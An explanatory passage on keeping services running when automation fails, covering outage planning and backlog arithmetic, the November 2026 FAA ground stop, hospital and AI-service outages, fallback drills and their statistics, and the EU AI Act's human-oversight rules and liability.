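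## Running the service while the automation is unavailable

Even people who have kept their skills usually cannot do as much by hand as the automation did, and the information they need may be inside the failed system. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance which work to continue during an outage and how to catch up on the rest.

### Planning for an outage

Each function of a service has a *maximum tolerable downtime*, the longest it can stop without causing serious harm. A hospital preparing for an outage of its electronic record system might start with a table like this one. The times are invented, and each hospital would have to set its own.

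| Function | Can stop for | Reduced service | Information to keep outside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving medicines | Under an hour | Nurses work from printed charts | Each patient's medicines, doses and allergies |
| Urgent blood tests | About an hour | Staff phone the results to the ward | Paper forms, labels and ward telephone numbers |
| Outpatient clinics | A day | Doctors see only patients who cannot wait | Appointment lists for the next few days |
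| Billing | A week | None | None |

People have to be able to sustain the reduced service for as long as the outage might last. Nurses could perhaps run everything on paper for two hours by skipping their breaks, but not for three days.

If the network fails, staff may also lose access to any copy of the records stored on it. A separate computer on each ward could save the medicine charts every 15 minutes, with its own backup power and a printer connected by cable. The charts should show when they were last saved, because a six-hour-old chart won't include doses given since then.

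One person on each shift should have the authority to declare an outage and a rule for when to do it, such as after 15 minutes without reliable service. The rule matters most for intermittent faults, because the system repeatedly seems to recover and staff may keep retrying it.

Returning to the automated system can be as risky as the outage. Until staff have entered the doses they gave on paper, the screen may show a medicine as due when the patient has already had it. Staff should therefore enter medicines and allergies first, and the system should mark each patient's record as incomplete until they have finished. Reconnecting one ward before the others also makes sense, in case the system fails again under the sudden load.

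### How fast a backlog grows

Two simple formulas give a rough idea of how long the disruption will last:

backlog growth per hour = normal demand − manual throughput

time to clear the backlog = backlog ÷ (throughput after the repair − normal demand).

Suppose a hospital laboratory receives 120 samples an hour but can process only 45 an hour by hand during an outage. The backlog grows by 75 samples an hour and reaches 600 after eight hours. Once the system is back, the laboratory can process 150 an hour, but 120 new samples still arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only 30 an hour. Clearing it takes 20 hours, so the eight-hour outage disrupts the laboratory for 28 hours in total.

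| Change to the example | Backlog after 8 hours | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 20 hours |
| Staff process 60 samples an hour by hand | 480 | 16 hours |
| Doctors order 30 fewer tests an hour during the outage | 360 | 12 hours |
| The laboratory can process only 125 an hour after the repair | 600 | 120 hours |

Ordering fewer tests helps this much only if patients never need the omitted tests, since a postponed test joins the queue later. A laboratory that runs close to its limit on an ordinary day (last row) has almost no spare capacity for catching up, however well its staff work by hand.

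Staff also have to enter the 360 results they produced during the outage. If a technician enters 30 an hour, this takes 12 hours. If the laboratory can process only 140 samples an hour during that time, clearing the backlog takes 24 hours instead of 20. If staff declare the outage an hour late and do nothing in that hour because they expect the system to return, they add 45 samples to the backlog and an hour and a half to the recovery.

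The order of work matters as much as the total. If 30 of the 120 samples arriving each hour are urgent, staff can process all the urgent ones by hand, as long as somebody sorts the samples on arrival. If staff instead work in order of arrival, an urgent sample that arrives after eight hours has 600 others ahead of it, more than 13 hours of manual work.

### The US air traffic outage of November 2026

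On 13 November 2026, radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights in the United States. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Within about 45 minutes, the agency had stopped almost all departures nationwide. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

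Controllers could not do the same work by hand, because they need the network to reach the aircraft. As Bohrer and D'Innocenzio explain in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (2026), controllers at each centre talk to pilots through distant radio sites connected to the centre by telecommunications lines. Controllers also need to see an aircraft appear on a colleague's screen before handing it over.

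Pilots could still talk to nearby aircraft by radio and see other traffic on their onboard equipment. Many planes also carry satellite phones, and a control tower without a radio can signal to pilots with a bright light. These backups can help aircraft land safely, but they cannot replace a working centre when thousands of aircraft need to be kept apart.

The FAA therefore cut the work down to what controllers could manage. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, as Sunny K S (2026) reports in *Why the FAA Ordered the Biggest US Ground Stop Since 9/11*. Controllers continued to handle them, and the FAA let critical flights such as medical evacuations depart. By 7:05 p.m., 670 flights had returned to their departure airports and 157 had landed elsewhere. *Flights halted at airports across US* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA did not order aircraft to land immediately, as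 it had after the September 11 attacks. This was a good way to reduce service because each landing reduced the workload. Fewer than 400 aircraft remained in the air by the time the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, briefed reporters that evening.

#### The router in Arkansas

On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House committee what had gone wrong, JC Post reported in *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026). A contractor, L3Harris, was replacing old copper lines with optical fibre. On 21 October, technicians tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. On 13 November, a technician tried again. The router would not configure properly because the main fibre line had an undetected fault, but the technician forced the installation through. The router then set off a flood of messages over the backup copper line, and the flood spread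 through the national network.

The network received more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. These attempts disrupted both the primary and backup lines at the centres, much as a failure in a single power room had done in New York in 1991. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

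The parties still disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, believes it worked as the installer had configured it. On 2 December, Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that a configuration error and inadequate monitoring had both contributed, and that both the FAA and L3Harris needed to monitor the network better. Officials initially said they would also check for a link to a new AI system for rerouting flights, but that system only sends recommendations to the centres, and the testimony concerned the router.

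Technicians had installed the same kind of router at least 68 times without trouble. Even if all 68 installations were equally risky, the failure rate could still be as high as 4 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). The failed attempt in October was much more specific evidence about this site. The discovery that the backup line could spread the fault came at a bad time, on a Friday afternoon. A sensible rule would be to stop after a failed installation until someone has explained it, and to make any further attempt at a quiet hour, with a tested way to disconnect the new equipment quickly.

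#### How many flights airlines cancelled

The best figure for 13 November itself is the FAA's count of about 12,462 cancellations, 9,082 of them by major airlines. The agency said some had causes unrelated to the ground stop.

Other reports differ mainly because they cover different periods. EconoTimes' *U.S. Air Travel Remains Disrupted Sunday as 2,000 Flights Are Canceled* (2026) reports that airlines cancelled more than 6,400 of 41,000 scheduled flights on Saturday and about 2,000 on Sunday. Cartwright's *FAA Ground Stop* (2026) reports just over 1,400 for Sunday, from a count taken before the day was over. Adding Saturday's cancellations to the FAA's figure gives roughly 18,900 over two days, and adding Sunday's gives between 20,000 and 21,000 over three.

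The "nearly 20,000" cancellations that Richardson (2026) reported in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* are therefore plausible for the whole weekend but far too many for Friday alone. ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026) gave more than 12,500 for Friday and Saturday together, but it did so on Saturday morning, with most of the day still to come. None of these figures separates the cancellations that the ground stop caused from the rest.

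The weekend also shows the limits of the backlog formulas. The network was unstable for less than five hours, but aircraft and crews had ended up in the wrong places, so airlines could not use their full capacity when the airspace reopened. An airline's recovery plan has to track where its crews are as well as how many passengers are waiting.

#### Delta's weight-and-balance failure

Later in November, Delta's weight-and-balance system failed, and crews used manual workarounds. Such a system calculates an aircraft's weight and how it is distributed, which pilots need to set the trim and take-off speed. This work suits a manual fallback much better than air traffic control does, because each calculation concerns one aircraft, which can wait at the gate until somebody has checked the calculation. The fallback still needs passenger and cargo figures from outside the failed system, and enough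 trained people to keep up with the schedule.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The attackers also damaged the devices that linked the substations to the control rooms, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. According to an analysis by the SANS Institute and the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre (2016), the companies sent staff to the substations to work the equipment by hand. They restored power to everyone within about six hours.

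The companies still had breakers that people could close by hand and staff who knew how to do it. Their task was also easier than the air traffic controllers', because a closed breaker can supply thousands of homes without further attention, while a controller has to keep directing each aircraft until it lands.

More than two months after the attack, the control centres were still not fully working, Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016, so staff had to keep operating some equipment by hand on site. Zetter also noted that many American power companies lack this kind of manual backup and might find it much harder to recover from a similar attack. For a designer, it is cheaper to keep a hand-operated breaker than to reinstall one that was removed as obsolete.

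### When hospitals lose their records

Hospitals have long dealt with outages. Dean Sittig and colleagues (2014) surveyed 50 American health organisations, and 70 per cent reported at least one unplanned outage of more than eight hours in the previous three years.

Delay is the clearest measured effect of outages. Ethan Larsen and colleagues (2019) found that laboratory results took 62 per cent longer on average during outages. At one centre, Andrew Harrison and colleagues (2019) compared about 4,100 surgical patients whose operations coincided with an outage to a similar number whose operations did not. The outage group spent about 10 per cent longer in the operating room and 4 per cent longer in hospital afterwards. The difference in deaths within 30 days was not statistically significant.

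Ransomware attacks, which can disable many of a hospital's systems for weeks, seem to do far more harm. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay (2023) studied their effects on older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Hospitals treated 17 to 25 per cent fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. These results are a strong reason to plan for an outage of several weeks, but they should not be applied to a record system that is down for an afternoon.

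Many hospitals have a plan for outages that staff do not follow. In 2018, Larsen and colleagues searched about 80,000 reports of safety problems and found 76 that described an outage. In 46 per cent of those reports, staff had not followed the outage procedures or had none to follow. They had carried out the procedures successfully in only 28 per cent. Nearly half of the 76 reports concerned laboratory work, often because staff had trouble identifying patients or passing on results. These percentages cover only reported problems, so they may overstate how often procedures fail.

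Drills address this problem most directly. A ward that works on paper for an hour will find out whether the printer works, whether the forms still match current practice, and whether younger doctors have ever written a prescription by hand. The evidence that drills improve patients' outcomes is much weaker, partly because serious outages are rare and differ from one another. During a drill, a hospital can at least measure how long results take and use its own manual throughput in the backlog formula.

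### When an AI service goes down

An organisation that relies on an AI model usually reaches it over the internet and cannot repair it. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. According to the company, it had installed new monitoring software across its systems, and the software sent so many requests that it overwhelmed the servers that manage those systems. Stored network addresses kept the services running for a short time, which hid the problem while the installation continued. Engineers needed the overloaded servers to remove the software, but were largely unable to reach them.

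This outage closely resembles the FAA's. Both began with planned work, and in both cases a flood of messages spread the fault. Maintenance is a common cause of outages. A series of American failures in November 2026 also hit cash machines, Outlook and iCloud. Almost all came from routine maintenance or software bugs, according to eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026). In the same article, Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that organisations are under pressure to patch many at once.

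Another company's model can serve as a fallback, but it may fail at the same time. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. In June 2024, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had trouble on the same day as ChatGPT. TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users might have overloaded them, but did not confirm this. A customer who needs the second model during a major outage should reserve capacity on it and find out which cloud and network companies the two services share.

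A second model may also behave differently from the first. Instructions written for one model can work badly with another, and a program that expects a certain format may reject the second model's reply. If an agent stops halfway through a job, its replacement needs a record of what the first agent has already done. An organisation can find many of these faults by sending a small share of its everyday work, perhaps 2 per cent, to the second model and comparing the results. There is little evidence on how well such arrangements work in practice, because service providers publish accounts of their outages more readily than their customers do.

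A simpler program is more likely to be available, but it does less. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 customer enquiries an hour, and a basic menu can handle 600 of them, such as questions about deliveries. The other 400 go to 20 employees who can each answer ten an hour. The backlog grows by 200 enquiries an hour, so the company has to decide which customers can wait until the next day. A company that plans only for the menu might expect to keep 60 per cent of its service and overlook the queue for the rest.

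### Old capability does not return by itself

Permanently switching off a system creates the same problem, but with no end date. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found they no longer knew how to do the work properly. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running.

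The researchers studied only one firm, mainly through interviews, so their findings cannot establish how common the problem is. Withdrawing automation does not always reveal a loss of skill, since the Norwegian doctors found about as many polyps after their AI was removed as before it was introduced. But those doctors had kept performing the whole examination themselves throughout the trial, while the accountants had left much of their task to the software.

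An organisation can also lose the posts, paper forms and equipment that its old way of working depended on. Kalle Lyytinen, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, told AFP that companies are cutting the staff who maintain their systems and replacing some of them with AI, which leaves fewer people who understand how the whole system fits together. Hiring would not quickly replace that knowledge, because new employees first have to learn the particular system.

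Before withdrawing a system, an organisation should have people do a share of the real work without it. If ten accountants need three times as long as expected for the first 50 cases, the firm can postpone the switch, train them or hire help. The firm should also keep the old system's records readable after the switch, because staff may need to see how the system reached the figures they have inherited.

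## Testing the fallback and assigning responsibility

Before the system goes live, someone such as a plant manager, a hospital's safety officer or a regulator has to decide whether people and machines will perform as planned without the automation. The best evidence they can ask for is a drill in which the automation stops or goes wrong and the people on duty have to cope.

### How to run the drill

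Suppose a chemical company wants an AI model to run a tower like the one at Yokkaichi and assures its managers that "this crew can run the plant for 48 hours without the AI".

1. **Make the claim specific.** "This crew" could become "any crew on the roster", and "run the plant" could become "keep the level within 10 per cent of its target without an emergency shutdown".
2. **Choose the failures.** The model should stop with an alarm in one drill and fail silently in another. The crew should also face conditions the model was not built for, and a network failure that takes away the screens as well. Somebody outside the design team should pick some of the faults, because designers tend to test the ones they have already thought of.
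3. **Set the pass mark beforehand.** It should come from the time available before harm occurs. A company that sets it after seeing the results can pass almost any crew.
4. **Use ordinary staff on an ordinary shift.** The company can draw the shift at random, nights and weekends included. The engineer who built the model should not help unless they would also answer the phone at 3 a.m.
5. **Run it unannounced where that is safe.** Drivers take over faster when they can anticipate the request, and a crew that has been warned will probably look better too. The company can switch off the model on the real tower on a quiet day, with an observer ready to switch it back on. More dangerous faults belong on a simulator. Staff should know that surprise drills happen, and agree on a phrase that ends one if a real emergency begins.
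6. **Record what happens.** The observer notes when the fault began, when someone noticed it, when the crew had stable control, what errors they made, and how it ended.
7. **Run one failure with nobody responding.** The crew does nothing on the simulator, and the observer checks whether the automatic response reaches a safe state in time. Engineers still have to test the real valves during a planned shutdown.

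The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Failure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model stops and sounds an alarm | Stable control within 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Level sensor drifts without an alarm | Crew notices within 25 minutes | Nobody notices; an interlock shuts the tower down after 40 minutes |
| Network and screens fail | Stable control within 20 minutes | 18 minutes |
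| Model stops and nobody responds | Safe state within 25 minutes | 22 minutes |

The crew missed the drifting sensor, and the interlock saved the tower. The manager should reject the claim that the crew can handle this fault, even though nobody was hurt in any of these drills. The company could add a second level sensor of a different type, with an alarm when the two disagree, and repeat the drill with another crew.

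### What a run of successes can show

If a crew passes every drill, the highest failure rate that is still plausible (at the 95 per cent confidence level) is

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of drills).

If takeover succeeds in all thirty drills, its failure rate could still be 9.5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of drills gives a quick approximation of this figure. If the automation fails twice a year, that rate would mean a failed takeover about every five years.

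| Failure rate to rule out | Successes needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One failure in 30 raises the highest plausible failure rate to about 15 per cent. Explaining the failure away or fixing something small, then starting the count again, makes the test much weaker. A crew that really fails one time in ten has only a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 drills in a row, but a 35 per cent chance of passing at least one such series if the company lets it try ten. The person judging the design should therefore ask to see the results of every drill, including those the company calls practice runs. Starting again is fair after a real redesign, since the old results describe a different system.

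The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real failures. Thirty drills with the same three crews provide little evidence about how a fourth would perform, and if every drill began with an alarm, they provide none about silent failures. If the slowest takeover in 30 drills took 12 minutes, up to about 10 per cent of takeovers could still take longer.

Nobody will run 30 drills of 48 hours each. A single successful drill has almost no statistical value, because a failure rate of up to 95 per cent remains plausible. It is still worth running because it can reveal problems that a short drill cannot, such as a night shift with nobody qualified or a handover at which the new crew misreads the paper log. A company could combine one long drill with many short ones that test only the takeover. That would not establish a 1 per cent failure rate over 48 hours, and if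 the consequences of failure are serious enough to require that rate, the design should not depend on the crew.

### Three established kinds of test

In the annual operating test for American **reactor operators**, instructors introduce faults into a control-room simulator. Examiners list beforehand the critical tasks that the crew must complete to keep the plant safe. This is the closest of the three to the drill above, although the crew knows it is being tested and expects trouble.

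Software tests airport screeners during real work by inserting fake images of weapons or explosives into X-ray pictures of luggage at unpredictable times. It then tells them whether they spotted the fake. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper by staff of the European Union's data protection supervisor, recommends something similar for people who oversee automated decisions. The method can give each person hundreds of trials at little cost, which no plant drill can match. It measures only whether people notice the kinds of threat in the image library, not what they do next.

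Software companies cause real failures on purpose. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off Netflix's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. This mainly tests whether the automatic fallback works. The method suits services where a failed test means a few customers have to reload a page, and a company can start with a small share of its traffic. It is too dangerous to use on a reactor or an aircraft carrying passengers.

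### Signs that the fallback exists only on paper

Someone who cannot run a drill can still ask for records. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) sensibly recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct an AI's output, their reasons, how long they spend reviewing, and their training. It also warns that frequent corrections are not necessarily a good sign, so someone also has to read individual cases.

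These are the signs to take most seriously:

- **Nobody can say when the fallback last ran.** A procedure with no date, times or list of faults found has probably never been tried.
- **Managers discourage overrides.** Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could change the result, but the *TechDispatch* reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited it.
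- **People almost never disagree.** Police officers followed Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. That could mean the system is good, so an auditor should plant some wrong recommendations and count how many the officers accept.
- **Targets reward speed.** Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Management set targets for volume, and many staff sent the notices out without a proper review.
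- **The overseers have no power.** When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

A drill with volunteers would probably have missed the problems in Poland and Australia, because the staff may well have known how to override the system. Those organisations needed to test staff under their usual targets, with their usual manager watching.

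### What the EU's AI Act requires

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act deal with human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. Article 14 covers design. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to supply it in such a way that the overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

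- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (*Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon).

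Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027 and never have to comply, as long as the design didn't change significantly.

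Article 14 also doesn't directly cover many of the machines in the earlier sections. For aircraft, the EU has to take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. For machinery, the Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Those rules don't have to reflect Article 26, so they may include Article 14's requirements for the design but not Article 26's requirements for the people overseeing the machines.

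#### What the articles leave open

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires only that a person be able to override the system, not that one be present. The article sets no time limit for an override and no pass mark. Neither article requires drills, a minimum amount of practice, a minimum number of staff, or proof that an organisation could carry on without the AI. The only firm number is in a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, which requires two qualified people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt the police and border authorities from that rule.

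The stop function is also less protective than it sounds. It has to halt the AI system in a safe state, but the process the AI was controlling may not be safe afterward. If the model at Yokkaichi shuts down cleanly, the two valves still need attention within about 15 minutes. A designer should therefore apply "safe state" to the tower.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure leaves out the errors the AI prevented, so it doesn't show that the AI made them worse overall. But it does suggest that people can keep deferring to a machine, a tendency the law only requires them to be aware of.

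Standards were supposed to fill in the detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission published draft guidance in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations themselves would come later.

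*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that if anything settles whether a human fallback is real until late 2027, it will be contracts. That is too sweeping for fields with their own rules, such as aviation, but seems right for an ordinary company buying an AI system. The buyer could make part of the payment depend on passing the drill, and specify in the contract which failures the drill must cover and what the pass mark is. How much this protects the buyer depends partly on how large a penalty a court would enforce.

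### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

The *TechDispatch* lists twelve false assumptions about oversight, including that the system will hand over unusual cases, that operators have the authority and means to override it, and that they know what to do. Another is that operators will want to do the right thing. In an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first.

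The paper works well as a checklist but is weaker as evidence, because it collects cases in which oversight failed without estimating how often oversight works. Some of its examples are also shaky. It partly attributes the two 737 MAX crashes to overreliance on automation, although the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. Its call for standard ways to measure oversight is more convincing, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the same point. That framework defines effective oversight by whether it reduces harm, which is a better test than whether someone was watching.

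Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies can then make things worse, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable and that staff can oversee it as planned, and then to submit this evidence for public review.

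The AI Act arguably guards against part of this already. Article 14 directs human oversight especially at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, so oversight is not supposed to excuse a bad system. The law firm Arthur Cox also reports that, under the draft guidance, adding a person does not remove a system's high-risk status. This closes an obvious loophole, but a company can still tell a nervous regulator or customer that someone will catch the errors.

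One could also reply that a poor reviewer may still be better than none. A reviewer who catches 14 per cent of harmful decisions and wrongly overturns very few good ones does some good if the agency would use the algorithm anyway. If the agency would have dropped the algorithm without a reviewer, the 86 per cent of harmful decisions that get through count against the oversight rule. The disagreement therefore depends largely on what the agency would have done without the rule, which will differ between agencies.

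Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers will fail and wants institutions designed to account for this. His proposals include rotating overseers, having several people decide together, publishing tests of overseers' performance, and letting people challenge decisions in court. This seems compatible with Green's view, and the two could be combined by not counting oversight as a safeguard until a drill has shown that it works. Laux concedes that his approach would not eliminate AI's risks. The *TechDispatch* adds that the approach may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased.

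### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but Elish writes that "the moral crumple zone protects the integrity of the technological system". People blame the nearest operator instead of examining the design.

Several earlier cases fit this at least partly. AT&T blamed its employees for the New York outage, although regulators also found failures in equipment and management. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the safety operator but not the company, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator was watching television and was not blameless, but Uber had designed a job that depended on constant attention. By contrast, a French court convicted Air France and Airbus over flight 447, though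 only 17 years after the crash.

Misplaced blame is unfair, and it also gives the wrong party a reason to act. Suppose a manufacturer could spend $2 million on a second sensor and prevent crashes with an expected cost of $10 million. If the manufacturer has to pay for all the harm, it will fit the sensor. If courts put 90 per cent of the cost on operators and their employers, the sensor would save the manufacturer only $1 million, which is less than the $2 million it would spend, so it has a financial reason to leave the sensor out.

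| Who pays | What this encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Care and attention | The operator cannot change the design or afford the damage |
| The operator's employer | Enough staff, training and drills | The employer may not be able to find faults inside the product |
| The manufacturer | Better sensors, defaults and overrides | Customers have less reason to keep their staff in practice |
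| Whoever the contract names | Terms that suit the particular system | The stronger party may push the cost onto the weaker one |

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how an authorised car drives while it is driving itself. This protection ends when the time allowed for a takeover runs out, so its fairness depends on how long that time is. The EU's revised product liability rules, adopted in 2024, treat software as a product, which should make it easier to hold the maker of a defective system liable. The EU's AI Act provides for fines but does not give an injured person a right to compensation.

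It would be reasonable to hold each party liable for its own decisions. The manufacturer should answer for the sensors, the override and the time allowed for a takeover, and the employer for staffing and operator practice. The operator should answer only for choices they could realistically have made differently. Accident investigators sometimes check this with a *substitution test*, in which they consider whether another person with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation.

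The drill directly tests whether a competent operator could be expected to cope. If 25 of 30 ordinary operators miss a drifting sensor, it makes little sense to punish an operator who missed the same fault in a real failure. If 29 of 30 catch it, that operator's conduct deserves a closer look, though the company should have expected an occasional miss. A company that never ran the drill should find it hard to argue that a competent operator would have coped.
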